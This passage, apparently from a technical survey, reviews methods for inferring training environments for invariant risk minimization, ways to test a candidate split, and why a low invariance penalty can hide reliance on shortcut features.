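The experiments suggest that the learned weight helped more than the new penalty. With inferred environments and a fixed weight, the new penalty had worse average results than ZIN on every task except land cover. Learning the weight instead reduced average error on house prices from 0.334 to 0.262 and raised worst accuracy on CelebA from 55.4% to 61.8%. The old penalty with the learned weight reached 69.0% on CelebA.

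Wang and colleagues say that in their simulation the invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the shortcut's reliability averages exactly 50% over the four test sets. With those settings, no predictor can average more than 80% accuracy, yet they report 89.2% for the learned weight with inferred environments and 86.7% for IRM. The experiment must have used different settings from those described, so these figures are not useful evidence for the method.

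### Alternating clustering and invariant learning

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM) uses no auxiliary variable. One part clusters the data, another looks for features that are invariant across the clusters, and the two share their results throughout training. The original version works on raw features. A kernel version works on learned representations, so it is more suitable when individual inputs, such as pixels, have little meaning.

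Both versions assume that shortcuts differ more between clusters than invariant features do. If the first clusters instead group examples by how the invariant feature relates to the label, the invariant learner will discard that feature. The next round of clustering will then start from this mistake, so alternating between clustering and invariant learning can strengthen a wrong partition as easily as a right one.

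HRM had mixed results in Lin and colleagues' comparison. It scored 50% in every time-based simulation, no better than guessing between two classes. On house prices, it had the second-lowest worst-case error after ZIN, 0.572 compared with 0.670 for ERM. Giving it the year of construction as an extra input reduced its average error from 0.462 to 0.422 but raised its worst-case error slightly, to 0.587.

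EDNIL (2022) replaces the clusters with a neural network that has several output heads, one for each inferred environment. Each head must specialise in a different version of the relation between the shortcut and the label. If each head specialises in one class instead, the partition only sorts examples by label. EDNIL uses only inputs and labels, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too.

### When assigning by loss is safe

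DynaInfer, the method in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, also groups data without side information, but it groups whole trajectories. Each trajectory records a system's state over time, such as the numbers of predators and prey in an ecosystem. Each environment has its own differential equation, and the trajectories have no environment labels.

The model has parameters $\theta$ shared by all environments and parameters $\phi_e$ for each environment $e$. A penalty on the size of $\phi_e$ keeps as much of the dynamics as possible in the shared part. Training alternates between two steps:

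1. Hold the networks fixed and assign each trajectory $x^i$ to the environment whose network predicts its rate of change best:

$$\hat e_i=\arg\min_e\int\Big\|\frac{dx^i_t}{dt}-h(x^i_t;\theta,\phi_e)\Big\|^2dt.$$

2. Hold the assignments fixed and retrain $\theta$ and all the $\phi_e$.

This is the same kind of assignment that maximises ZIN's regret penalty. It is dangerous for single images because each has only one label, so a constant classifier can fit all the examples of one class. A trajectory contains many measurements that follow the same equation, and all of them must go to the same environment. Trajectory identity therefore has the same role as ZIN's auxiliary variable.

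The paper proves that the loss never rises from one round to the next. Under an extra condition, every decrease is at least some fixed amount, so the loss can fall only a finite number of times. The proof requires an exact minimum in the second step, which neural network training doesn't guarantee. The proof also doesn't show that the assignments are correct. Like k-means, the method can stop at a poor grouping.

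In DynaInfer's experiments, the inferred labels quickly approached the true ones. The training sets were small, with 36 trajectories from nine predator–prey environments, 30 from three chemical systems and 32 from four fluid-flow environments. DynaInfer uses the labels to adapt predictions to each environment, so the experiments don't test them with an IRM penalty.

### Learning transformations instead of a partition

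Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery (UAED), by Matymov and colleagues, creates environments by changing the data. Someone first chooses a family of transformations $T_\gamma$, such as different backgrounds or strengths of colour correlation. Training then learns a probability distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over the setting $\gamma$, together with the main model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}[R^{\gamma}(\theta)]+\eta\,P(\theta;\Pi_\phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

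The penalty $P$ can be the IRMv1 penalty averaged over transformations or the V-REx variance across them. The last term measures how far the learned distribution has moved from a starting distribution $\Pi_0$. Training alternates between updating $\phi$ and updating $\theta$.

ZIN searches for environments that increase the penalty, but UAED chooses its distribution to minimise the whole objective. The distribution could therefore concentrate on one easy transformation, which would reduce the V-REx penalty to zero and leave IRM with a single environment. The KL term discourages this, so both its weight $\beta$ and the starting distribution matter. Matymov and colleagues argue that the IRM version discovers environments with conflicting shortcuts, but the objective alone doesn't reward such conflict.

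The theory bounds the average loss under a new distribution of transformations. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound grows by $\sqrt{r/2}$ if the new distribution has a KL divergence of at most $r$ from the learned one. If the test data always use one transformation, and the learned distribution gives it a probability of 10%, then $r=\ln 10\approx2.3$ and the extra term is 1.07. This is more than the maximum loss, so the bound is uninformative. At a probability of 50%, the extra term is still 0.59.

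Matymov and colleagues report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks than the versions with fixed environments. Choosing the transformations requires knowing what can change without changing the label, which is much of what other methods try to infer. In Colored MNIST, a distribution over every strength of colour correlation can even include the reversed correlation used in the test.

### Comparing the methods

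The table compares what each method needs and what its theory supports.

| Method | Information needed | Guarantee | Stability of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIN | An auxiliary variable that meets both conditions | Selects the invariant features if the full objective is solved exactly | Partition is fixed before the penalty starts; depends on warm-up and penalty weight |
| TIVA | Part of the input that is unrelated to the label but informative about the shortcut | None for a flexible model that also sees this part | Same two stages, plus gates or adversarial training |
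| Total-variation IRM | The same auxiliary variable as ZIN | A solution exists; training settles at some point | Learned penalty weight, but another network to train |
| HRM and EDNIL | An assumption that the inferred groups differ mainly in the shortcut | No identification from inputs and labels alone | An early mistake can reinforce itself |
| DynaInfer | Several measurements from each unit, all from one environment | Loss never rises if each retraining is exact | Can stop at a poor grouping |
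| UAED | Transformations that change the shortcut but not the label | Bounds loss close to the learned distribution | Can concentrate on easy transformations if $\beta$ is small |

Published scores don't show which method is best, because Wang and colleagues obtained very different results when they reran EIIL, ZIN and TIVA on tasks from the earlier papers. The table shows the original value followed by the rerun value. TIVA's original values come from its version for complex inputs.

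| Method | CelebA, worst accuracy | House prices, average error | Land cover, worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.5%, then 72.4% | 0.96, then 0.36 | 64.8%, then 66.1% |
| ZIN | 67.3%, then 60.3% | 0.33, then 0.32 | 66.1%, then 64.7% |
| TIVA | 60.3%, then 72.8% | 0.31, then 0.39 | 68.3%, then 53.5% |

The ranking changes on all three tasks. This may be partly because the rerun gave EIIL and TIVA the auxiliary variables on some tasks and used slightly different inputs for house prices. Even so, EIIL's score on CelebA changed by 22 points, more than the original gap between EIIL and ZIN.

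When a suitable record of time, place or device exists, ZIN is the most reasonable starting point because its assumptions are explicit and its training is comparatively simple. The record should be coarse enough that many examples share each value, and the main model should not receive it as an input. Without such a record, it is better to use TIVA and the clustering methods to propose a partition, then check it against whatever is known about the shortcut.

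## How to test a split before training on it

Each of the checks below can expose a bad partition before any invariant training, but none can certify a good one.

| Check | What it needs | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty against random splits | A fixed ERM model and examples it was not trained on | The penalty falls within the range of the random splits |
| Label balance | Labels | Class shares differ, or a pseudo-environment lacks a class |
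| Exposure | A measurement of each suspected shortcut | The shortcut predicts the label equally well in every pseudo-environment |
| Predictability | A classifier that guesses the pseudo-environment from the input | The guesses are almost always right |
| Annotated sample | About 200 hand-checked examples | The shortcut is equally common in both subsets of a class, or label errors gather in one subset |
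| Stability | Several repeats with new random seeds | The partitions overlap little more than chance |

### The penalty against random splits

A permutation test compares the invariance penalty of one trained, frozen ERM model on the candidate split with its penalty on 1,000 random splits. Each random split comes from shuffling the pseudo-environment labels among the examples, which keeps the sizes the same. If more than 5% of the random splits have a penalty at least as high as the candidate's, the penalty shows no clear difference between the pseudo-environments.

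The test should use examples the model hasn't trained on, because a network that has memorised them has almost no loss left to compare. The shuffles take little compute with IRMv1, since each example's contribution to the slope needs computing only once. The regret penalty needs new local classifiers for every shuffle, so only a hundred shuffles may be practical.

The raw penalty is hard to interpret without this baseline, because squaring a slope turns sampling error in either direction into a positive number. If the true slope in an environment is $g$ and the contributions of single examples have variance $\sigma^2$, the squared slope measured on $n$ examples averages

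$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With squared loss and a weight of 0.5, the correct shape predictor on Colored MNIST has a true slope of zero. Each example contributes −0.5 to the slope if shape agrees with the label, which happens 75% of the time, and 1.5 if it doesn't, so the variance is 0.75. With 500 examples per environment, noise alone gives a penalty of about 0.0015 in each environment, or 0.003 in total. That is about half the colour predictor's true penalty, which is 0.0063 when a brightness proxy puts 30% of the images in the wrong bin.

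The random splits must have the same subset sizes as the candidate split because small subsets are noisier. Dividing the same 1,000 examples into 50 and 950 raises the noise from 0.003 to 0.016.

An overconfident model also inflates the penalty, even with unlimited data. If the ERM model gives colour a weight of 0.9 instead of the optimal 0.7, its predictions are too large everywhere, and the IRMv1 penalty is 0.26 on random halves and 0.32 on the recorded environments. Comparison with the random baseline shows that only the difference of 0.06 comes from the split.

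A useful split can fail this test if the data set is small. The brightness split would beat 95% of random splits only about four times in ten with 500 images per bin, but more than eight times in ten with 1,400.

Passing the test is weak evidence for a split built from a reference model's errors, because such a split makes that model's penalty large by design. The harmful split by shape agreement passes as easily as the ideal split by colour agreement. When a partition is learned from side information, as in ZIN, learning the assignment on one part of the data and testing it on another keeps chance differences found by the search from counting.

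### Removing the noise from the estimate

We can also remove the sampling bias directly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* multiplies the slopes from two separate batches of the same environment instead of squaring one slope. The errors in the two batches are independent, so the product equals $g^2$ on average, with no noise term. The paper's sample code takes the two batches from alternate examples in a shuffled list.

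*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives an equivalent correction based on the squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes:

$$\widehat{|G|^2} = \frac{B_{\text{big}}\,|G_{\text{big}}|^2 - B_{\text{small}}\,|G_{\text{small}}|^2}{B_{\text{big}} - B_{\text{small}}}.$$

Noise adds $\sigma^2/B$ to each squared length, so multiplying by the batch size $B$ makes the noise terms equal, and the subtraction cancels them. For the shape predictor, the noise terms are $500\times0.0015=0.75$ for a batch of 500 and $250\times0.003=0.75$ for a batch of 250, so the estimate is zero on average, as it should be. If the large batch consists of two small ones and we average the small-batch term over both, the formula reduces to the product of the two small batches' slopes.

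An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise or even negative. With 500 examples per environment, the product estimate for the shape predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.004, not far below the 0.0063 that we hope to detect for colour. The correction also does not remove the effect of overconfidence, so we still need random splits to judge the result.

The bias matters more during training because a large penalty weight multiplies it. At a weight of 1,000, the bias of 0.003 becomes 3, four times the shape predictor's risk. Since the noise term shrinks as the predictions shrink, the uncorrected penalty pushes even a correct model towards predicting zero.

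### Label balance

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022; not the team that developed GALA) proposes two criteria for inferred groups. Its analysis covers groups formed from the shortcut, or from the shortcut and the label together, and assumes that the shortcut and the invariant feature are independent given the label.

The *label balance* criterion requires the ratio between any two classes to be the same in every group. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. For a predictor that ignores the shortcut, the odds of a class given its output are

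$$\text{odds in group } g = \text{evidence from the output} \times \text{class odds in group } g.$$

Under their assumption the evidence is the same in every group, so unequal class odds make the invariant relation look unstable.

When Chen and colleagues ran EIIL on MultiNLI, they found a severe case in which the ratio of the first class to the second was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. If an invariant feature triples the odds of the first class, then, considering only these two classes, an example with that feature has a 90% probability of belonging to the first class in one group and 34% in the other. An invariance penalty would therefore discourage the model from using the feature.

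Their correction gives each example of class $y$ in group $g$ the weight $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$, which makes the class shares equal across groups. This can make even the split of Colored MNIST by colour usable, although training on it earlier gave the ERM solution. After weighting, both classes are equally common among the red images and among the green ones, so colour carries no information about the label, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups.

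The same correction can do harm when the environments differ in their inputs for ordinary reasons. Suppose digits from 5 to 9 make up 70% of one environment and 30% of the other. Label 1 then makes up 60% of the first and 40% of the second, but an image of those digits has label 1 with probability 75% in both, so the invariant relation is intact. Weighting the classes changes that 75% to 67% in the first and 82% in the second. Whether to weight therefore depends on why the classes differ. Weighting suits groups that an algorithm built using the shortcut and the label, but environments defined by a recorded hospital or year may not need it.

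### Exposure of every shortcut

The other criterion, *falsity exposure*, concerns any feature $h$ computed from the shortcuts. If $h$ has the same relation to the label in every group, it must carry no information about the label. Chen and colleagues prove that otherwise the best predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint uses $h$ as well as the invariant feature.

The table applies both criteria to five splits of the pooled Colored MNIST data.

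| Split | Share of label 1 in each subset | Criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 50% and 50% | Exposure |
| Colour | 85% and 15% | Label balance |
| Whether colour agrees with label | 50% and 50% | Neither |
| Whether shape agrees with label | 50% and 50% | Exposure |
| Label | 100% and 0% | Neither, as written |

Sorting by label (the last row) passes because the balance formula compares only classes that appear in both groups, but the resulting split is useless for invariant learning. A practical check should also require every class to appear in every pseudo-environment.

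Exposure is harder to check because you have to measure the shortcut. The test compares how well each suspected shortcut predicts the label in the different pseudo-environments. A large difference for one shortcut does not show that the others differ too, and EIIL can fail by exposing one shortcut but not another. Suppose there are two binary shortcuts, independent given the label, and one is stronger. A reference model that uses only the shortcuts follows the stronger one whenever they conflict, so whether it is right on an example depends only on that shortcut. The weaker shortcut predicts the label equally well among the errors and the correct answers, so an invariant learner keeps it.

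Chen and colleagues built Patched-Colored MNIST, a dataset where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, shape 75%, and the position of a small black patch 70%. At test time, colour and patch position are unrelated to the label. EIIL split this dataset into groups with nearly equal class shares, so label balance did not cause its failure.

### A remedy and its results

Their method, SCILL, builds groups in which the reference model's output no longer reveals the label:

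1. Put all examples in one group.
2. Use a t-statistic to compare the reference model's average log-odds for the two classes. A large value means that its output still separates them.
3. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, cut the group at the median output and repeat step 2 on both halves.
4. Weight the classes within each final group as described above, then train with an invariance penalty.

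The table gives test accuracy with the IRM penalty. Models trained on MultiNLI can learn the rule that when two sentences share many words, one follows from the other. HANS is a set of sentence pairs on which that rule fails. All settings were chosen using data from the test distribution, which makes every method look better than it otherwise would.

| Method | Patched-Colored MNIST | HANS |
|---|---|---|
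| ERM | 54.5% | 64.9% |
| EIIL | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| EIIL with class weights | not reported | 63.9% |
| SCILL without class weights | 53.5% | 65.9% |
| SCILL | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Split by true colour agreement | 63.9% | not applicable |
| SCILL with the true shortcuts | 70.2% | not applicable |

Both parts of SCILL seem to matter, since class weights did not help EIIL on HANS and SCILL lost most of its advantage without the weights. But if the reference model captures the shortcuts perfectly, the weights alone remove every association between shortcut and label, so good results may not come from the invariance penalty. On HANS, with settings chosen on ordinary validation data, SCILL scored 69.1%, while two earlier methods that used the same reference model without an invariance penalty scored 69.1% and 69.2%.

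The exposure theorem also explains less of the MNIST result than it seems to. A perfect predictor that uses shape and patch would still follow shape whenever the two conflict, because shape is right more often. It would reach 75% at test time, well above the 63.9% in the table. Imperfect training probably also contributed to the shortfall, for example through a penalty that failed to remove colour completely.

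SCILL also needs a well-chosen threshold. On Patched-Colored MNIST, thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 gave six to nine groups and similar accuracy, but a threshold of 5 gave 15 groups and accuracy fell to 58.8%.

### Predicting the environment from the input

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* proposes also checking whether the inputs reveal the environment. It estimates the mutual information between the environment and each input column, and requires the largest value to be at least 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits). With two equal environments and a binary feature that is on half the time, this minimum corresponds to guessing the environment correctly from that feature about 66% of the time.

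The paper applied the check to four industrial data sets.

| Data set | How the environments were made | Largest information from one column | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scania trucks | Clusters of a first model's residuals | 0.396 | 0.000 |
| C-MAPSS (simulated jet engines) | Recorded operating condition | 0.501 | 0.007 |
| Gas sensors | Recorded batch | 0.591 | 0.132 |
| MetroPT-3 (machine sensors) | Clusters of the inputs | 0.626 | 0.469 |

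All four scores are at least about eight times the floor, but the highest, for MetroPT-3, is the least informative because its environments are clusters of the inputs, so the inputs were bound to predict them. The paper gives this construction as the reason for an unusual MetroPT-3 result in its companion check, which tests whether a model's predictions account for the link between environment and target.

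Colored MNIST is a counterexample to the paper's claim that an invariance penalty has no effect below the floor. The next table shows how much information colour and shape *together* give about the environment.

| Split of Colored MNIST | Information (nats) | Value for IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded environments | 0.001 | Useful |
| Whether colour agrees with label | 0.07 | Ideal |
| Whether shape agrees with label | 0.21 | Harmful |
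| Colour | 0.69 | Useless |

IRM learns from the recorded environments even though they fall far below the floor, because the relation between colour and label changes between them. In the first three rows, neither colour nor shape alone helps predict the environment, so the paper's column-by-column version would reject all three and accept only the useless split. The floor makes more sense under the paper's own assumption that the label's distribution given the whole input never changes, so that environments differ only in their inputs.

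For IRM, very high predictability is the more useful warning, because the network can then satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut, as with the brightness bins. Moderate predictability is only weak evidence for or against a split.

### A small annotated sample

A few hand-checked examples can be more informative than any of these statistics because they add information from outside the data set. For each example, an annotator records the suspected shortcut, such as the background, and independently decides what the object is. The annotator should not see the pseudo-environment or the original label.

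Random sampling wastes most of this effort. On Waterbirds, 200 random training images would include only two or three waterbirds on land. A better sample has 50 examples from each combination of class and pseudo-environment, or 200 in all for two classes and two pseudo-environments.

The next step is to compare the subsets *within* each class, so that a difference in class shares isn't mistaken for a difference in the shortcut. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues found mostly usual backgrounds in one environment and mostly unusual ones in the other, which is the pattern to look for. A weaker contrast can still be visible. In FEED's partition, about 20% of the waterbirds in one environment were on land, compared with fewer than 1% in the other. In samples of 50 waterbirds from each environment, that would be about ten on land in the first and none in the second.

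The annotator's judgement of the object stands in for the invariant feature, so it should agree with the recorded label about equally often in every pseudo-environment. On Colored MNIST, someone reading the digits would easily spot the harmful split, which groups images by shape agreement, because the digit would match the label in every image of one subset and in none of the other. The same comparison shows whether an error split has put the mislabelled examples together in one subset.

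With 50 examples per cell, the difference between two percentages can have a standard error of up to 10 points. This is precise enough for most error-based splits but not for a weak proxy such as brightness. The brightness bins differ by only four points in how often colour agrees with the label, so the random-split test on the full data set suits them better.

### Stability across seeds

One way to test a split is to repeat the whole construction with different seeds, including the training of any reference model, and compare the resulting partitions. The environments are numbered arbitrarily, so they need to be matched across partitions first.

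The raw share of examples with the same assignment in both splits can be misleading, because two unrelated splits that each put 5% of the examples in the smaller environment agree on about 90% of examples by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It is near 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical partitions. Another useful test is to vary any setting that should not matter much, such as by stopping the reference model one epoch later.

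If different seeds produce very different partitions, training on one of them means relying on chance. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about the split's quality, because a method can repeat the same mistake every time. For example, it could split the data by label or by colour on every run.

### What inputs and labels cannot settle

No check that uses only inputs and labels can identify which feature is invariant, as Colored MNIST and MCOLOR showed. The split by colour agreement would score the same on both datasets, although it is ideal for Colored MNIST and harmful for MCOLOR. An annotator can describe an image, but deciding whether its shape or its colour *should* determine the label requires a judgement about the task.

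Chen and colleagues call the independence assumption behind both their criteria their most central assumption. It can't be tested either, because the test requires knowing which features are invariant and which are spurious. The assumption could fail on bird photographs if, among waterbirds, ducks usually appeared on water and gulls on land. Splitting the photographs by background would then also split the waterbirds by species, and the relation between a bird's shape and its label might differ between the subsets even with balanced classes.

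No check can find a shortcut that never fails in the training data, such as the coloured patches that appeared only on benign skin lesions. Finding the problem would require new images or someone who knows why the patches are there.

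## What a low penalty does and does not show

An invariance penalty may fall to zero because the model has stopped using the shortcut. It may also fall because the environments are too few or too similar, because the formula covers only part of the invariance condition, or because the network has memorised its training data. These last problems can occur even with correctly recorded environments, and pseudo-environments add others.

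### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y$ of plus or minus 1, a vector of invariant features $z_c$ and a vector of shortcut features $z_s$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

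The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the shortcut features $z_s$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner receives an input $x=f(z_c,z_s)$, from which both vectors can in principle be recovered. It has unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

Let $d_s$ be the number of shortcut dimensions and $m$ the number of environments. When $f$ and the representation are both linear, there are two cases:

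- If $m>d_s$, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the shortcut features, apart from degenerate choices of environments.
- If $m\le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses shortcut features, and has lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimises error among the representations that satisfy its constraint, so its optimum then relies on shortcuts.

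The proof of the second case combines the shortcut features into a single number, $p^\top z_s$, that has the same relation to the label in every training environment. For two Gaussian classes, this only requires $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ to be the same for every $e$. That gives $m$ equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which have a solution when the means are linearly independent.

Suppose two shortcut features have unit variance and means $(1,2)$ in one environment and $(2,1)$ in the other. Each feature's mean changes between the environments, but their sum has mean 3 in both. Classifying by the sign of the sum gives an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 15.9% for a single invariant feature with mean 1 and unit variance. Since the sum has the same distribution in both environments, a correctly scaled predictor based on it has zero IRMv1, V-REx, regret and matching penalties. If the means at test time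 are $(-1,-2)$, its error rate is 98.3%. A third training environment with means $(3,1)$ would show that the sum is not invariant, and no nonzero linear combination of the two features has the same mean in all three environments.

This predictor uses only shortcuts. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, if the classes are not too unbalanced, it beats the best invariant predictor in every environment where the combined shortcut separates the classes better than the invariant features do.

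With 10 invariant and 90 shortcut dimensions, the theorem requires 91 environments, but most methods for building pseudo-environments produce two. An error split can still rule out the shortcuts with two environments if the second reverses every shortcut mean in the same proportion. The means are then linearly dependent, and no informative combination of shortcuts satisfies the constraint. However, an error split may reverse only the shortcut that the reference model used.

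### A nonlinear model can look invariant

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that works as intended only near the training data. They draw a ball around the mean of the shortcut features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of the examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor is the same as ERM's.

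With 100 shortcut dimensions of unit variance, balls of radius 14 leave out fewer than four training examples in a million. The penalty is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero. But if there are two training environments and the test environment's mean is at least 34 from the centre of every ball, the predictor matches ERM on about 98% of test examples. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, its test error rate exceeds 95%.

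The construction proves that a predictor can have a low penalty and still fail far from the training data. It does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, so the paper's conclusion that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting is stronger than the construction alone supports. The construction also needs test inputs unlike any in training, and Colored MNIST has none because every combination of shape and colour occurs in the training environments.

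### What IRMv1 leaves unchecked

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues give a version of Colored MNIST in which this matters. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape, colour and the label each take the value 1 or -1.

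Consider predictors whose sign follows shape and whose size depends on whether colour agrees with shape. Let the size be $a$ when they agree and $b$ when they conflict. If colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$, the slope is zero when

$$a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1) = a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at two rates satisfies it at all of them. The solutions have either $a=b$, which gives the correct shape predictor (0.8) or zero, or

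$$a+b=1.25 \quad\text{and}\quad a^2+b^2=1,$$

which gives the sizes 0.956 and 0.294. The table compares the better of these two arrangements with ERM and full IRM, using half the squared loss. At test time, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Size if colour agrees with shape | Size if they conflict | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
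| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the outputs they list give 0.30.)

The scalar solution has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, but it relies on colour and has a higher test loss than ERM. Adding training environments with other colour rates would not help, because its slope is zero in all of them. A linear classifier with more inputs would not help either. Kamath and colleagues prove that linear classifiers of any dimension allow exactly the same predictors as the scalar version.

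All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so they have the same 90% accuracy at test time. The harm is misplaced confidence, which matters if someone uses the outputs as probabilities. For predictors of this form, the extra solution exists only when the invariant feature, shape, agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. The problem therefore can't appear in standard Colored MNIST, where they agree 75% of the time.

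A second penalty can detect failures that the first one misses. When colour and shape conflict, the average label in the direction of shape is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, while the scalar solution outputs 0.29 in both. A flexible local classifier would correct this, so the regret is positive. The risks also differ slightly between the environments. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses this failure and adds V-REx's equal-risk condition to the scalar one. For the predictors above, equal risks force $a=b$, which leaves only the shape predictor and the zero predictor. However, the combination shares V-REx's weakness when one environment has noisier labels.

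### A memorised training set

We saw earlier that the penalties fall towards zero when a network memorises its training data. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a bound for IRMv1. If the risks in all the environments add up to at most $\delta$, and the slope $g$ in each changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the scale changes, then

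$$g^2 \le 2L\delta \quad\text{in every environment.}$$

A downhill step of size $|g|/L$ lowers the risk by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the risk can't go below zero, the slope must be small when the risk is small.

With squared loss and predictions close to plus or minus 1, $L$ is about 2, so a total risk of 0.001 limits the squared slope to 0.004, whatever features the network uses. By comparison, the colour predictor with weight 0.7 has a squared slope of 0.0196 in each of the original Colored MNIST environments. The regret penalty also becomes small, because regret can't exceed the risk. The matching penalty does too, because predictions that match every label have the same average for each class in every environment.

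Held-out examples avoid this problem, but not the failures described above, which occur even with unlimited data.

Yoshida and Slavakis instead change the training penalty. They square each example's slope before averaging, and the result, $J_e$, is never smaller than the squared average slope. Because $J_e$ is an average over examples, they can extrapolate it beyond the training environments, as Krueger and colleagues did with risks. One version adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments to the sum of $J_e$ over environments. The other gives extra weight to the environment with the largest $J_e$. With two environments, it can use twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller.

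Over the last 50 epochs of training on Colored MNIST, ordinary IRMv1 had an IRMv1 penalty near zero but lower test accuracy than the new variance and worst-case versions, whose penalties stayed higher. Ranking these models by lowest penalty would have put the least accurate one first. Final accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 68.1% for the variance version and 66.8% for the worst-case version. The gains were less consistent on other datasets. On PACS, the variance version reached 75.9%, compared with 76.7% for ERM.

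The new quantity, $J_e$, may help training, but it is a poor measure of invariance. The correct shape predictor on Colored MNIST has an average slope of zero but a $J_e$ of 0.75 in both environments, because noisy labels give individual examples large slopes. $J_e$ also falls to zero if the network fits every label, so using it can delay the collapse but not prevent it.

### Environments that hardly differ

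As the brightness bins showed, the penalty on a shortcut depends on the square of the gap between the environments. The table shows how quickly the penalty shrinks as that gap narrows, for the colour predictor with weight 0.7 and with colour's average agreement with the label fixed at 85%.

| Gap in colour's agreement with the label | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.157 |
| 10 points | 0.039 |
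| 2 points | 0.0016 |
| None | 0 |

The predictor relies entirely on colour in every row. With a 2-point gap, its penalty is below 0.003, which is the penalty the correct shape predictor gets from sampling noise alone with 500 examples per environment.

Grunenwald and colleagues varied this gap in their text-classification experiments. For two of their three shortcut mechanisms, they kept the shortcut's average agreement with the label at 85% and set the two environments equally far above and below it, so a gap of 20 points meant agreement of 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy on reversed test data tended to rise as the gap widened.

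Small gaps may be harder to use in other settings. Grunenwald and colleagues had about 70,000 to 100,000 training texts per data set and trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model, which limits sampling noise and memorisation. They leave full fine-tuning to future work.

A large gap between environments doesn't guarantee that IRM will work either. In another experiment, models predicted professions from biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's typical gender in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. When this relation reversed at test time, IRM's accuracy averaged 78.8% across ten pairs of professions, compared with 43.4% for ERM. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, worse than guessing, although the environments differed by the same 19 points.

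Yoshida and Slavakis found a similar effect in regression simulations where the environments differed only in the scale of their noise. The weights on the shortcuts should be zero, and the table gives their mean squared error.

| Noise scales of the two environments | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
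| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Extrapolation helped in most cases, but every method relied more on the shortcuts as the environments became more alike.

### Which features an objective keeps

A low penalty can also mean that the model has shrunk its use of a shortcut without giving it up. Wang and colleagues explain this pattern, which we met with V-REx, by distinguishing penalties that can remove a feature from those that can only shrink it. Their basic model has one feature and two weights: $w$ lets the feature into the representation, and $\theta$ uses it in the prediction. Apart from a constant, the training objective is

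$$-a\,w\theta+\tfrac12(c+\lambda_4\gamma)\,w^2\theta^2+\tfrac12(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)\,w^2+\tfrac12\mu\,\theta^2.$$

Here $a$ is the feature's association with the label, $c$ the curvature of the loss, $\mu$ the weight decay, and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. A penalty on the representation has weight $\lambda_2$, and one on the final prediction has weight $\lambda_4$. Their main result gives the feature's influence on the prediction once training has settled:

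$$|w\theta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{c+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

A large enough finite $\lambda_2$ removes the feature completely, while raising $\lambda_4$ only reduces its influence. Near the point where the model does not use the shortcut, V-REx and IRMv1 both act mainly like the $\lambda_4$ term. Methods that match average features across environments act like the $\lambda_2$ term.

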